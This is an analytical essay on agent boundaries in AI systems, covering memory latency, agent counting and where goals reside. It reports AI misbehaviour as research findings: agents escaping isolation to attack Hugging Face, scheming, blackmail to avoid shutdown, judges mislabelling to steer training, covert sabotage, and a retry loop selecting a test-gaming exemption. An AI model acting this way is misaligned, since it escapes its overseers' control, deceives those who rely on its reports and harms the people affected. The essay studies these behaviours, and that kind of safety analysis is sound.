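If memory lookups can take up 10% of each one-second step, the networked store allows about one lookup per step. A store inside the program allows about 953, including the time a small local model takes to convert the query into numbers for matching by meaning. If a remote service does that conversion, the networked store allows only 0.36 lookups per step, so the system cannot check its memory at every step.

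Khan and Lipizzi's main experiment gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini 24 security alerts in each workload, half of them reworded duplicates. The models could see only the last four exchanges, so they forgot earlier alerts. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked the store and blocked repeats, but it had only 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. Khan and Lipizzi ran five workloads for each model and changed only the lookup delay. With the store inside the program, neither model repeated an investigation. With 30 milliseconds of added delay, the models repeated an average of 4.0 to 4.4 of the 12 duplicates. At 110 milliseconds, no lookup could finish within the limit, and both models repeated an average of 7.2.

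In a second experiment, a model had to recall five travel constraints that were no longer in its view. Models without memory tools recalled none, but recalled all five when told to restate the constraints in every reply. Four GPT-5-class models with a fast store recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average, and blocking duplicate notes raised this to between 4.8 and 5.0. The store had kept everything the models saved, but each model read it only once per run, and repeated notes crowded out some of the constraints. Khan and Lipizzi therefore do not claim that the travel store was extended working memory. In 25-turn conversations, the store with duplicate blocking cost less than restating the constraints.

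The experiments show that a delay can change what a system does, but they provide much less support for treating speed as a boundary. In the alert experiment, slow lookups returned the same correct answers as fast ones, and mistakes appeared only because the time budget, which the designers chose, prevented some checks. Raising the budget to 500 milliseconds reduced GPT-5 nano's repeats at the longest delay to 1.6. Retrieving the store's contents once at the start of each turn, with no further checks, left averages of only 0.6 and 0.4 repeats. A slow store can therefore do nearly the same job as a fast one if the scaffold uses it sensibly, although a single retrieval misses duplicates that arise within a turn. Khan developed the fast store used in the tests, but this matters less for the comparison of delays because every condition used the same store.

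Clark and Chalmers reject the idea that a poor connection is enough to exclude a memory. In their example, Lucy's biological memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain, but they say she still believes what she can retrieve without a struggle. Khan and Lipizzi class Otto's notebook as long-term memory because it is too slow for working memory, but Clark and Chalmers count it as part of Otto. Speed may therefore distinguish working memory from long-term memory, but a store isn't outside the agent just because it is slow.

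The criterion also depends on the speed of the model. If a reasoning step takes ten seconds instead of one, the model has time for about ten lookups in the networked store per step, so the store becomes eligible even though neither it nor the network has changed. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence and concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of a thinker. They present the extended mind as motivation for the engineering work, but the results do not depend on it.

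### What recent surveys count, and why

Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, treats tools and external memory as parts of the agentic system, though he acknowledges that they could be viewed as parts of the environment. He reasons that using them often takes a single call, which the model has learned from examples, rather than a long sequence of observing, reasoning and acting. He also assumes that an agent has at least a basic ability to use tools and can fall back on documentation, usage samples and immediate feedback. For complex tools without training data, he makes an exception, since reinforcement learning's separation of agent and environment may fit them better.

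These reasons concern how hard a tool is to use, whereas Clark and Chalmers ask what job it does. Under Schneider's approach, the test runner is clearly part of the system because one familiar command starts it. The search engine is too, although it fails most of the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. A company's unusual release program might begin as environment and become part of the system once the model has learned to use it. Schneider also notes that a web browser can be a tool for accessing services or an environment in which a system carries out tasks.

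*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, lists memory and tools among an agent's components and describes tools as the functions the agent uses to interact with its external environment. A database that the agent reaches through a tool belongs to that environment. The survey focuses on where attacks can enter, which, according to the survey, depends largely on the environment. Its division matches the conclusions above about the memory file and the shared database, but it gives no philosophical argument for them.

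*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) analyzes the model, the harness, the environment and the user who delegates authority as a single unit, so it does not have to choose where the agent ends. Memory and the descriptions of tools belong to the harness, and the environment supplies the possible actions and their consequences. The survey combines the four because changing the available commands or the form of feedback can change results without changing the weights. This is useful for reporting a result because it requires a researcher to describe all four, but it does not identify which of them was responsible for the result.

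van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, but they treat the unit of analysis as a question of its own when they discuss thinking. Their reason is that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once a harness is added. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Similarly, a system that keeps a map in a file can keep track of places that the model alone would lose, and they describe such a map as a property of the system. Studies of thinking in these systems examine different units, so their results may not be about the same thing.

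The textbook cites Clark and Chalmers and compares the harness's external storage to a notebook. The comparison is looser than the original argument, because Otto routinely consults his notebook, while the textbook's examples include logs and facts that the harness retrieves only when they are relevant. If a retrieval program often fails to find the note about the login folder, the model will act without it, and the note will be about as much a part of the agent as an address in a guidebook Otto has opened once is part of Otto.

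## One agent or many: sub-agents, copies and swarms

The login example's search sub-agent could be an agent itself whether it falls inside the wide boundary or outside the system boundary. One system can contain several agents, as Sutton and Barto's robot does.

### A tool to its caller, an agent from inside

The calling model sends a sub-agent the request "Find the code that checks passwords" and later receives a file name and a line number, as it might from any tool. It could not tell from this result whether a sub-agent or a plain text-search program had produced it.

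The sub-agent has its own context, which begins with the question, and its own control loop, which calls a model. The model opens a folder, finds only test files and tries another. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) likewise describes sub-agents as running their own cycles of planning and execution. A developer could also type the question straight into the sub-agent, making it an ordinary run with no caller.

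A run can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes how it relates to its caller and "agent" describes what happens within it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly separates a sub-agent's role from its origin. It uses "replicant" for a sub-agent that an agent creates to do part of a task, and also for a copy that an agent makes of itself to persist and do other work. An existing agent that is delegated a task becomes a sub-agent but not a replicant.

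### Four tests for one agent or two

One test of whether two runs are the same agent is whether they share a context. The search sub-agent receives the question but not the developer's request, and its caller receives the answer but not the search, so by this test they are two agents. But sharing is a matter of degree. Because the control loop shortens old material, the context at step 60 of a long run may contain almost nothing from step 5, yet few people would say that a new agent had taken over. A better test is whether one record feeds both sets of steps, even in shortened form.

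Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always punishes Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both as if they were one. The count therefore depends on whether one twin's success satisfies the other, and similar goals aren't enough. For example, two developers who each want their own repair accepted have similar goals, but only one can succeed.

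A tester could apply this to the sub-agent by hiding a comment in the code that says password checks have moved to a different service. A sub-agent that reports only on the file it was asked about is pursuing the narrow task. If it also mentions the comment, it is serving the caller's larger goal. Even then, the goal test can count separate agents as one, as Kenton and colleagues' procedure did with the human and the robot.

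Runs that the goal test would count as one agent can count as separate agents if they can refuse requests or re-plan. If a sub-agent declines its caller's request to delete the failing tests, the caller must persuade it, replace it or give up. An ordinary program can fail, but it does not accept or refuse requests based on their purpose. Refusal is weaker evidence of separate agents within a single run, where a model may drop its own earlier plan, much as a person changes their mind.

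Counting agents by shared weights is the easiest of the four methods to apply, but it gives the strangest results. If one set of weights is one agent, then the system repairing the login page and a stranger's system using the same model to write a poem at the same moment are the same agent, even though neither run can affect the other.

### Three hard cases

Each cell in the table gives the number of agents a test finds.

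| Case | Shared context | Shared goal | Refusal or re-planning | Common weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, with separate contexts | three | one or three, depending on the instructions | three | one |
| One run whose model is replaced halfway | one | one, if the new model continues the task | one | two |
| Two models that share a memory store | between one and two | one or two | two | two |

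Arbel and colleagues illustrate the first case with an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. In the login example, a developer might start three copies and keep the best repair. If each copy is told to get the bug fixed, any copy's success satisfies all three, but if each is told to get its own repair chosen, they are rivals despite having identical weights. A copy made in the middle of a run is harder to classify, because the two runs share everything up to the split and nothing after it. From the split onward, though, the tests apply to them as they do to any other copies.

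In the second case, the control loop switches to a cheaper model at step 20 and passes on the whole context. The new model reads the old one's notes and continues the repair. There are two agents only under the weights test. The old model is no longer running, so the new one has no other agent to refuse, and if it changes the plan, that counts as the run changing its own plan. If the agent boundary is drawn around the model, however, one agent has replaced another. Whether a run can survive a change of model therefore depends on where the agent boundary lies.

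For the third case, suppose one model writes repairs, a different model reviews them, and both read and write the same memory file. By the previous section's argument from Otto's notebook, the file could count as part of each, which gives two agents that share a part. The reviewer can reject a repair, so there are two agents by the refusal test. There are also two by the goal test if the reviewer's instructions are to find faults whatever happens to the repair, but only one if both models' only goal is to produce a safe login page.

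### Three reviewers and one verdict

A group might be an agent in addition to its members. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organized group can form its own judgments and goals and act on them, partly because a group's judgment on a question need not match what most of its members think.

Suppose the coding system sends its repair to three reviewing sub-agents. Each answers two questions, and the repair should go through only if both answers are yes.

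| Reviewer | Tests adequate? | Change secure? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

The control loop approves the repair if it takes a vote on each question and combines the results, but rejects it if it takes a vote on the final column. The reviewers' answers are the same either way, so the system's verdict depends on a few lines of aggregation code. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the same pattern in a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. It traces the puzzle to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court decisions and credits List and Pettit with its first mathematical treatment in 2002.

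More generally, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every possible set of individual judgments, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A designer therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. Voting only on the two questions gives up treating all propositions alike, because the group no longer votes on approval. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016), lecture notes on combining judgments in multi-agent systems, describes the field as full of such impossibility results.

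Whether reviewers vote on the questions or on the conclusion affects which repairs are approved. Suppose a repair is well tested and secure, and each of three reviewers answers each question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority is right on one question with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, so voting on the questions approves the repair with probability $0.896^2 \approx 0.80$. A single reviewer approves it with probability 0.64, so voting on the conclusion approves it with probability about 0.70. Any repair that passes a vote on the conclusion also passes a vote on the questions, so the two rules disagree on about one good repair in ten. If the repair is well tested but insecure, voting on the questions wrongly approves it about 9% of the time and voting on the conclusion about 7%. A developer who fears insecure code more than delay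 therefore has a reason to prefer voting on the conclusion.

These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on finding which part of a multi-agent system caused a failure, cites a 1992 result by Ladha that the advantage of a majority over its members weakens as their votes become positively correlated. Three copies of one model, given the same code and instructions, may well make the same mistakes. If they always agree, the two rules always give the same result and the panel approves the insecure repair 16% of the time, so for checking work it is equivalent to one reviewer.

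Discussion can change a group's judgments in a way that vote counting does not. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in discussions of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person for the benefit of many, all six found the harmful act more acceptable in groups. Testing each reviewer alone could therefore give the wrong idea of how the panel will judge. This influence is not enough to make the panel an agent, since the members of a crowd can influence one another too.

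A human committee that noticed it had judged the tests adequate and the change secure but voted to reject would probably reopen the question, whereas the aggregation code just applies its rule. If a programmer made the loop return such conflicts to the reviewers for another round, the panel would start to keep its judgments consistent, and the case for calling it a group agent would be stronger. To count as an agent under the causal rule, the panel would also need to change its verdicts when the consequences of approval changed.

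### Counting the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, agents meant to work in isolation began exchanging messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited METR, an AI evaluation organization, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

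OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, and a search for those that had used the main board returned 1,196 transcripts, one per run. An internal research model produced 1,074 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122. Counting agents by run therefore gives 1,196, counting by weights gives two, and counting by task gives at most 898, the number of tasks OpenAI says the test had. Runs with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams, but they used separate names.

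Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each handle on the board belonged to one consistent agent. With more transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to the run that wrote it, and they concluded that each handle usually did belong to one agent, apart from some cases of mistaken identity. After one agent accidentally posted as another, at least 19 began to publish keys for signing messages. One run also passed its notes to a newer run with the same task and a larger budget. The newer run chose a handle to distinguish itself and, in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, called the older run its predecessor. The two runs therefore remained separate agents on the board despite the handover.

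The two organizations' accounts name the acting unit in several ways.

| Wording | Source | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "agents", often with handles | Wijk and colleagues | run | about 1,200 |
| "the board", "the collective" | Wijk and colleagues | all participants together | one |
| "OpenAI models" | OpenAI's public post | trained model | two |
| "an instance of this model, harnessed as an agent" | OpenAI's technical report | run | one for each run |
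| "automated agent collective" | OpenAI's technical report | all participants together | one |

OpenAI's public post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the models communicated through unauthorized channels. Taken literally, this could mean two models talking to each other, although most of the messages passed between runs of a single model. The technical report's wording is less consistent. It describes "models, harnessed as agents", which makes the agent a model placed in a harness and so suits the model boundary. It also describes "agents harnessing this model", which makes the model something the agent uses and so suits the system boundary. Elsewhere its subject is an "evaluation workload", a term for a computing job that doesn't commit OpenAI to either boundary.

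Whether one instance or the whole group is treated as the agent affects how the events look. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of intrusions to one instance of the research model, while Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents working with several coordinators. These claims may be compatible, since one instance could carry out the decisive steps using what the others had found. But OpenAI's account would lead a reader to look for one culprit, while the account by Wijk and colleagues would suggest a failure of isolation.

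The whole board was probably not a single agent, though there is evidence that it was. The agents reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, and some took part in experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help others. They also had rules for assigning work and vetoing actions. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the first agent later accepted the takeover.

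On the other hand, volunteers for the risky experiments had to be recruited, and some hesitated or delayed until others pressed them to keep their word. An agent with a single goal wouldn't need to bargain with its own parts. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and others ignored requests to wait. At least one called the attack malicious and stayed out, although more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. The most active coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The small team with the shared file comes much closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group agent than the board does.

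### Whether one count is correct

One response to these figures is that the number of agents depends on why someone is counting. OpenAI's measures to stop the activity support this. It blocked the test and disabled 311 storage locations that the agents had used for messages. It also shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights, and six days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Blocking the test stopped runs, but counting only runs would overlook that the same model could do the same thing in a new test. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained access with material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, which a count by weights would miss. To stop the activity, OpenAI had to deal with the runs, the weights and the storage.

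Prediction calls for a different unit. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model whether a population of misaligned agents would grow or die out. They count active systems that can help to add further systems, and a controller with its internal sub-agents counts as one when they act as one system. Copying weights does not add a member unless the copy starts to take part. If $N$ members work together, $p(N)$ is the probability that a joint attempt to add members succeeds. A success adds $\kappa$ members for each existing one, and a fraction $\mu$ disappears in each period $\tau$. The population then changes according to

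$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

The population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.1$, for example, the threshold is a success probability of 0.2. Since larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. If members work alone, neither the success probability nor the direction of change depends on $N$.

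A critical size is meaningless without a unit. Suppose it is 200 systems, each with a controller and four sub-agents. That equals 1,000 model runs, and the prediction is the same in either unit. An error arises only when someone mixes the two, for example by comparing 300 runs with the threshold of 200 and expecting growth, when those runs make up only 60 systems. Crawley and Tanaka present their equations as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise forecasts, but the point about units doesn't depend on the details.

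To assign blame, *Law at the Speed of AI* groups an agent with all the agents that act under authority derived from it, and calls the group a "collection". The login system and its search sub-agent would be one collection. The coordinators on the message board had no authority to pass on, so they and the agents that followed their assignments would apparently not form a collection, however closely they worked together. Arbel and colleagues need two kinds of identification, one that connects each action to a responsible human and one that finds the AI agents whose goals a penalty could affect. Before asking who should bear responsibility, one has to know which of these ways of counting agents is in use.

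The opposing view is that there is a correct number of agents and that some of these counts are merely convenient. The twins are the best argument for it. Punishing Anna for what Betty does fails because of facts about the twins that no legal decision can change. Likewise, a developer cannot make three copies of a model into three independent reviewers by giving each a vote. Defenders of this view can also say that not everything we count is an agent. A file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, so the "two" in the incident is a count of models. The refusals and conflicts on the board are reasons not to count the whole collective as an agent.

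These arguments show that a count can be wrong, but not that only one can be right. A library with three copies of one novel has three volumes and one title, and both counts are correct because they are counts of different things. What we count depends on our purpose, but the facts then determine how many there are. OpenAI could not have chosen how many runs used the board, and Crawley and Tanaka cannot choose whether a controller and its sub-agents act as one system.

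The analogy with books fails when the separation between units is a matter of degree. One volume is clearly separate from the next, but two models that share a memory file may share some of their notes and some of their goals. For such a pair, even stating the purpose of the count may not settle how many agents there are. If the purpose is to correct a false note, the two models count as one, because one change to the file reaches both. If the purpose is to stop an unsafe repair, they count as two, because one model, the reviewer, can refuse the repair. If the purpose is to predict how the pair will behave next week, the answer may depend on how often the two disagree, which can only be learned by watching them work.

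## Which part of the system has the goal

The developer in the login example wants a page that rejects empty passwords. Knowing how many agents there are doesn't tell us which of them, or which part of one, has that goal. A goal here is an outcome that a system keeps moving toward by different means as its circumstances change.

### Five places where a goal can sit

| Place | Example in the login system | Who put it there | How long it lasts |
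|---|---|---|---|
| Trained dispositions | a tendency to make failing tests pass | the company that trained the model | until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| System prompt | an instruction to run the tests before finishing | the product's maker | until the maker edits it |
| User request | "Logins succeed when the password field is empty. Fix this." | the developer | one run |
| Memory file | a note that the demo account must keep working | an earlier run | until someone deletes the note |
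| Control loop | a rule that calls the model again until the tests pass | the product's maker | until the maker changes the code |

The system prompt, the request and the memory file reach the model as text. Trained dispositions determine what the model does with that text, and the loop's rule works even if the model never reads about it. In most runs all five of these parts favor the same goal, so ordinary runs reveal little about which of them matters.

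A conflict makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose one of the two login tests checks that an ordinary account rejects an empty password, while the other logs in to a demo account that has no password. A repair that does what the developer asked makes the demo test fail. The model could report the conflict, or it could exempt the demo account from the check, which would make both tests pass but leave an account that anyone can open.

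### How a loop pursues passing tests

Suppose that on each call the model makes the full repair with probability 0.98 and exempts the demo account with probability 0.02. The loop runs both tests after each attempt. If either fails, it undoes the change and calls the model again with the same context. By the same calculation as for the system that tries three times, the probability that the run has ended with the exemption after $n$ calls is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is about 0.51 after 35 calls and 0.87 after 100. The model's chance of choosing the exemption stays at 0.02 on every call, but given enough calls the system nearly always ends up with passing tests and an open account, because the loop undoes every other change.

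The loop is not an agent under the causal rule, but it makes the system persist, using means the model supplies. If the loop also copied each failure into the next context, the model might start to treat the demo test as a requirement, and some of the persistence would then come from how the model responds to the recorded failures.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task goal. By the developer's standard, this run drifted. But the loop's code contained nothing about safe logins, so the loop had no such goal to drift from. The definition takes the overall goal as given, so we can't use it to work out which part of the system had that goal.

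### The substitution test

A tester can look for the goal by swapping parts of the system. The tester pairs each of two models, A and B, with each of two system prompts, one with an instruction to get the tests passing and one with an instruction to report conflicts. The tester runs all four combinations many times with the same loop, memory file and request, and records how often the system exempts the demo account. The percentages below are invented to show the possible patterns.

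| Pattern | A, "pass tests" | A, "report" | B, "pass tests" | B, "report" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior follows the model | 80 | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| Behavior follows the prompt | 80 | 11 | 78 | 10 |
| Behavior follows the pairing | 80 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| No difference | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If behavior follows the model, the weights explain the difference between models A and B under these two prompts. A more forceful prompt might still change how both models behave, so the tester can't conclude that prompts don't matter.

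If the system's behavior follows the prompt, the prompt determines the content of its goal. The system adopts that goal only because both models learned in training to follow system prompts, and that disposition is in their weights.

In the pairing pattern, neither part has the goal by itself. The prompt changes A's rate by 70 points and B's by 1, and the 69-point difference comes from the combination. If nothing the tester varies changes the rate, the cause is probably something held constant, such as the loop. The tester would then have to vary the loop too, for a total of eight combinations.

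All of these conclusions depend on how much the tested models and prompts differed. The prompt would look more important if the two models were very similar, and vice versa.

### Changing the prompted goal, then the weights

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, changed the prompt and kept each model fixed. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a model has an ordinary task that it can complete honestly, and used GPT-4o to simulate the tools' replies. They counted a run as scheming if the model covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with its task. With no added goal, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. When the prompt also gave them a long-term goal, such as preserving themselves, the rate rose to between 74% and 81%. Without the goal, threats about the consequences of failure added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

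The models therefore differed by about 7 points once they had the goal, while having the goal made a difference of at least 42 points. This is close to the pattern in which behavior follows the prompt. The absolute rates are less reliable, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, and because the models, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by late-2026 standards.

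The check on their automatic judge is also weaker than it looks. Against human labels, the judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. These figures are possible only if it flagged every run in the sample, so the check can't show how well the judge recognizes runs without scheming. Some of the runs it flagged as scheming without an added goal may be false positives.

In a better-known set of scenarios, from a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing a user to avoid a shutdown. One prompt gave the model the primary goal of serving American interests. Some models reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing that goal, and chose blackmail.

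In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) kept scenarios of this kind fixed and changed the weights. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar temptations, and its average rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. So did a much smaller set of chats in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma. After that training, a model prompted with the same goal of serving American interests considered blackmail and rejected it, so the weights now limited how the model would pursue the prompted goal.

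According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this evaluation. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the score is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere, because Anthropic trained both on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 had no such training and still had a misbehavior rate of 0%, though they add that this does not guarantee safety in every situation.

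### One sentence, different models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, come closest to running the full substitution test on current models. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt gave the judges no goal beyond labeling and included one sentence on how developers would use the label.

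In the standard version, transcripts labeled non-compliant would be negative training examples, which would discourage such refusals. In the reversed version, transcripts labeled compliant would be the negative examples. Each figure below is the share of 90 calls in which the judge gave the wrong label.

| Judge | Standard | Reversed | No consequence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
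| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% | not listed | not listed |

Reversing the sentence reduced Opus 4.8's error rate by 71.1 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11.1% of standard calls, so the reversal can't have reduced its error rate by more than 11.1 points. At least 60 points of the reduction for Opus 4.8 therefore depended on which model read the sentence. The most natural explanation is that the Claude judges' weights carried a disposition to protect ethical refusals, and the sentence made the label relevant to that disposition. Some judges wrote this in their reasoning.

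These results don't show that GPT-5.5 lacks such goals. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, topics that often lead Claude models to object, and did not search as thoroughly for topics that might lead other companies' models to object.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. The disposition had apparently remained and was now expressed in a more acceptable way. A tester who counted only wrong labels would have missed this.

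### Goals inherited from the record

The history of a run can also carry a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt instructed them to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favor the environment. A drift score ranged from 0 (all the money followed the prompted goal) to 1 (all of it went against that goal). Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero.

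In the next test, GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from the prompted goal, and then a different model took over with the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in GPT-4o-mini's direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the prompted goal.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the same model but changed its goal in the system prompt from profit to minimizing emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. For some models, then, the record of past actions influenced behavior more than the current instructions did.

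Menon and colleagues also set the system prompt against the user's request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash models mostly followed the user. Which source of the goal a model follows depends on its weights, but also on the task. When models had to sort a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered easily from a record that had drifted from the goal.

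Lynch and colleagues report a stronger case of an inherited goal. They placed models in a fictional AI lab where the stored messages included objections the model had supposedly made to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro read these objections and interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered in secret, although many openly blocked or changed the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, and the researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on that model.

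### Why behavior leaves the goal open

An action results from a goal together with beliefs and abilities, so different goals can produce the same action. If a model exempts the demo account, its goal might be to make the tests pass. Its goal might also be a safe login page, and it might have exempted the account by mistake or because of a belief that the account is harmless. Or its goal might be to please the developer, with the demo test taken as a statement of the developer's wishes.

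Further experiments can rule out some of these explanations. If the tester tells the model that anyone on the internet can reach the demo account, a model that cares about safety should stop exempting it, while a model that cares only about the tests should continue. But a model that wants to please the developer would probably stop too. The tester could separate the safety motive from the wish to please by telling the model that the developer doesn't care about the demo account, but would then have to separate other explanations that predict the same behavior.

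Menon and colleagues ran into this problem. After taking over a drifted fund, some models put new money into profitable companies but kept the environmental shares they had inherited. The researchers call this drift because the prompt told the models to use the whole budget. In a similar experiment, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when the prompt stated that existing shares counted as part of the budget, and imperfectly when it did not. The researchers suggest that such models may have been uncertain about the goal, or may have read an ambiguous prompt to suit their existing preferences. They also suggest that the models that failed to switch after the prompt was edited may not have noticed the change or may have chosen to ignore it.

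The model's written reasoning can help choose between such readings. Lynch and colleagues use it, along with the alternatives the model had and its behavior in similar runs, but they treat the reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what produced the action.

### The self that a goal refers to

Some goals can't be located until we know what the model counts as itself. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues argue in *The Artificial Self* (2026) that a model could coherently draw the boundary of its identity in several places. The table applies six of these boundaries to a goal of self-preservation in the login system.

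| Identity | What "you" refers to | What preserving yourself might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | this one run | keeping the run from ending |
| Weights | the trained parameters | preventing deletion or retraining |
| Collective | all instances running now | ending this run if that helps the others |
| Lineage | the model family across versions | welcoming an upgrade |
| Character | a stable pattern of dispositions and values | getting that pattern into the next model's training data |
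| Scaffolded system | the model with its memory, tools and social context | protecting the memory file |

The same instruction can therefore produce opposite behavior. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues report that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change how it acts as much as giving it a different goal. This result depends on which goals and identities are compared, since any change of identity would look large next to a slight change of goal. Both changes are also made in the context while the weights stay fixed, so the result doesn't show which identity, if any, the weights make most likely.

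Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often in one scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that under a different name, the model detached from the character that safety training had shaped.

Another experiment in *The Artificial Self* tested which identities models prefer. Fifteen models from six companies each received an identity in the system prompt and rated switching to others on a scale from −2 to +2. Identities based on the weights or on character averaged about +0.6. A reworded version of the weights identity scored almost the same as the original, which suggests that the models responded to its meaning. A list of behavioral rules averaged −0.96, and a version of the weights identity with contradictions added averaged −1.72.

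The other experiment gave 13 models the six identities in the table and a minimal prompt that only named the assistant. Models assigned one of the six chose it as their favorite in 75% to 96% of trials, whichever one it was. With the minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 preferred the character identity. Depending on the model, the offered identity's general appeal accounted for 22% to 55% of the variation in ratings, and the identity assigned in the prompt accounted for 15% to 55%. This resembles a substitution test in which both the weights and the prompt matter, to degrees that vary by model. The assigned identity influenced Grok 4.1 and o3 the most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max were among the least flexible in their ratings.

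A follow-up experiment tested five models on contradictory versions of all six identities, over 4,200 trials. On average, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory version. But when a contradictory identity was already in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 setups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of these cases because they always preferred the identity they already had. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and sometimes explained them away.

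The models gave these ratings in a single exchange, and companies train their models in how to talk about themselves, so the ratings may not predict what a model does over a long task. They also don't determine where the agent ends. GLM-5 rated identifying with the scaffolded system favorably and GPT-5.2 rated it unfavorably, but the memory file has the same function in a coding system built on either model.

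### From a safe model to a safe system

A safe model does not guarantee a safe system, though people often infer one from the other. The evidence above shows three ways this inference can fail. A scaffold can put the model in situations that its safety training did not cover. Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to this gap. A scaffold can also give the model a record that carries another model's goal, as in the investment experiments. And a loop can select a rare bad output, as it does with the demo account.

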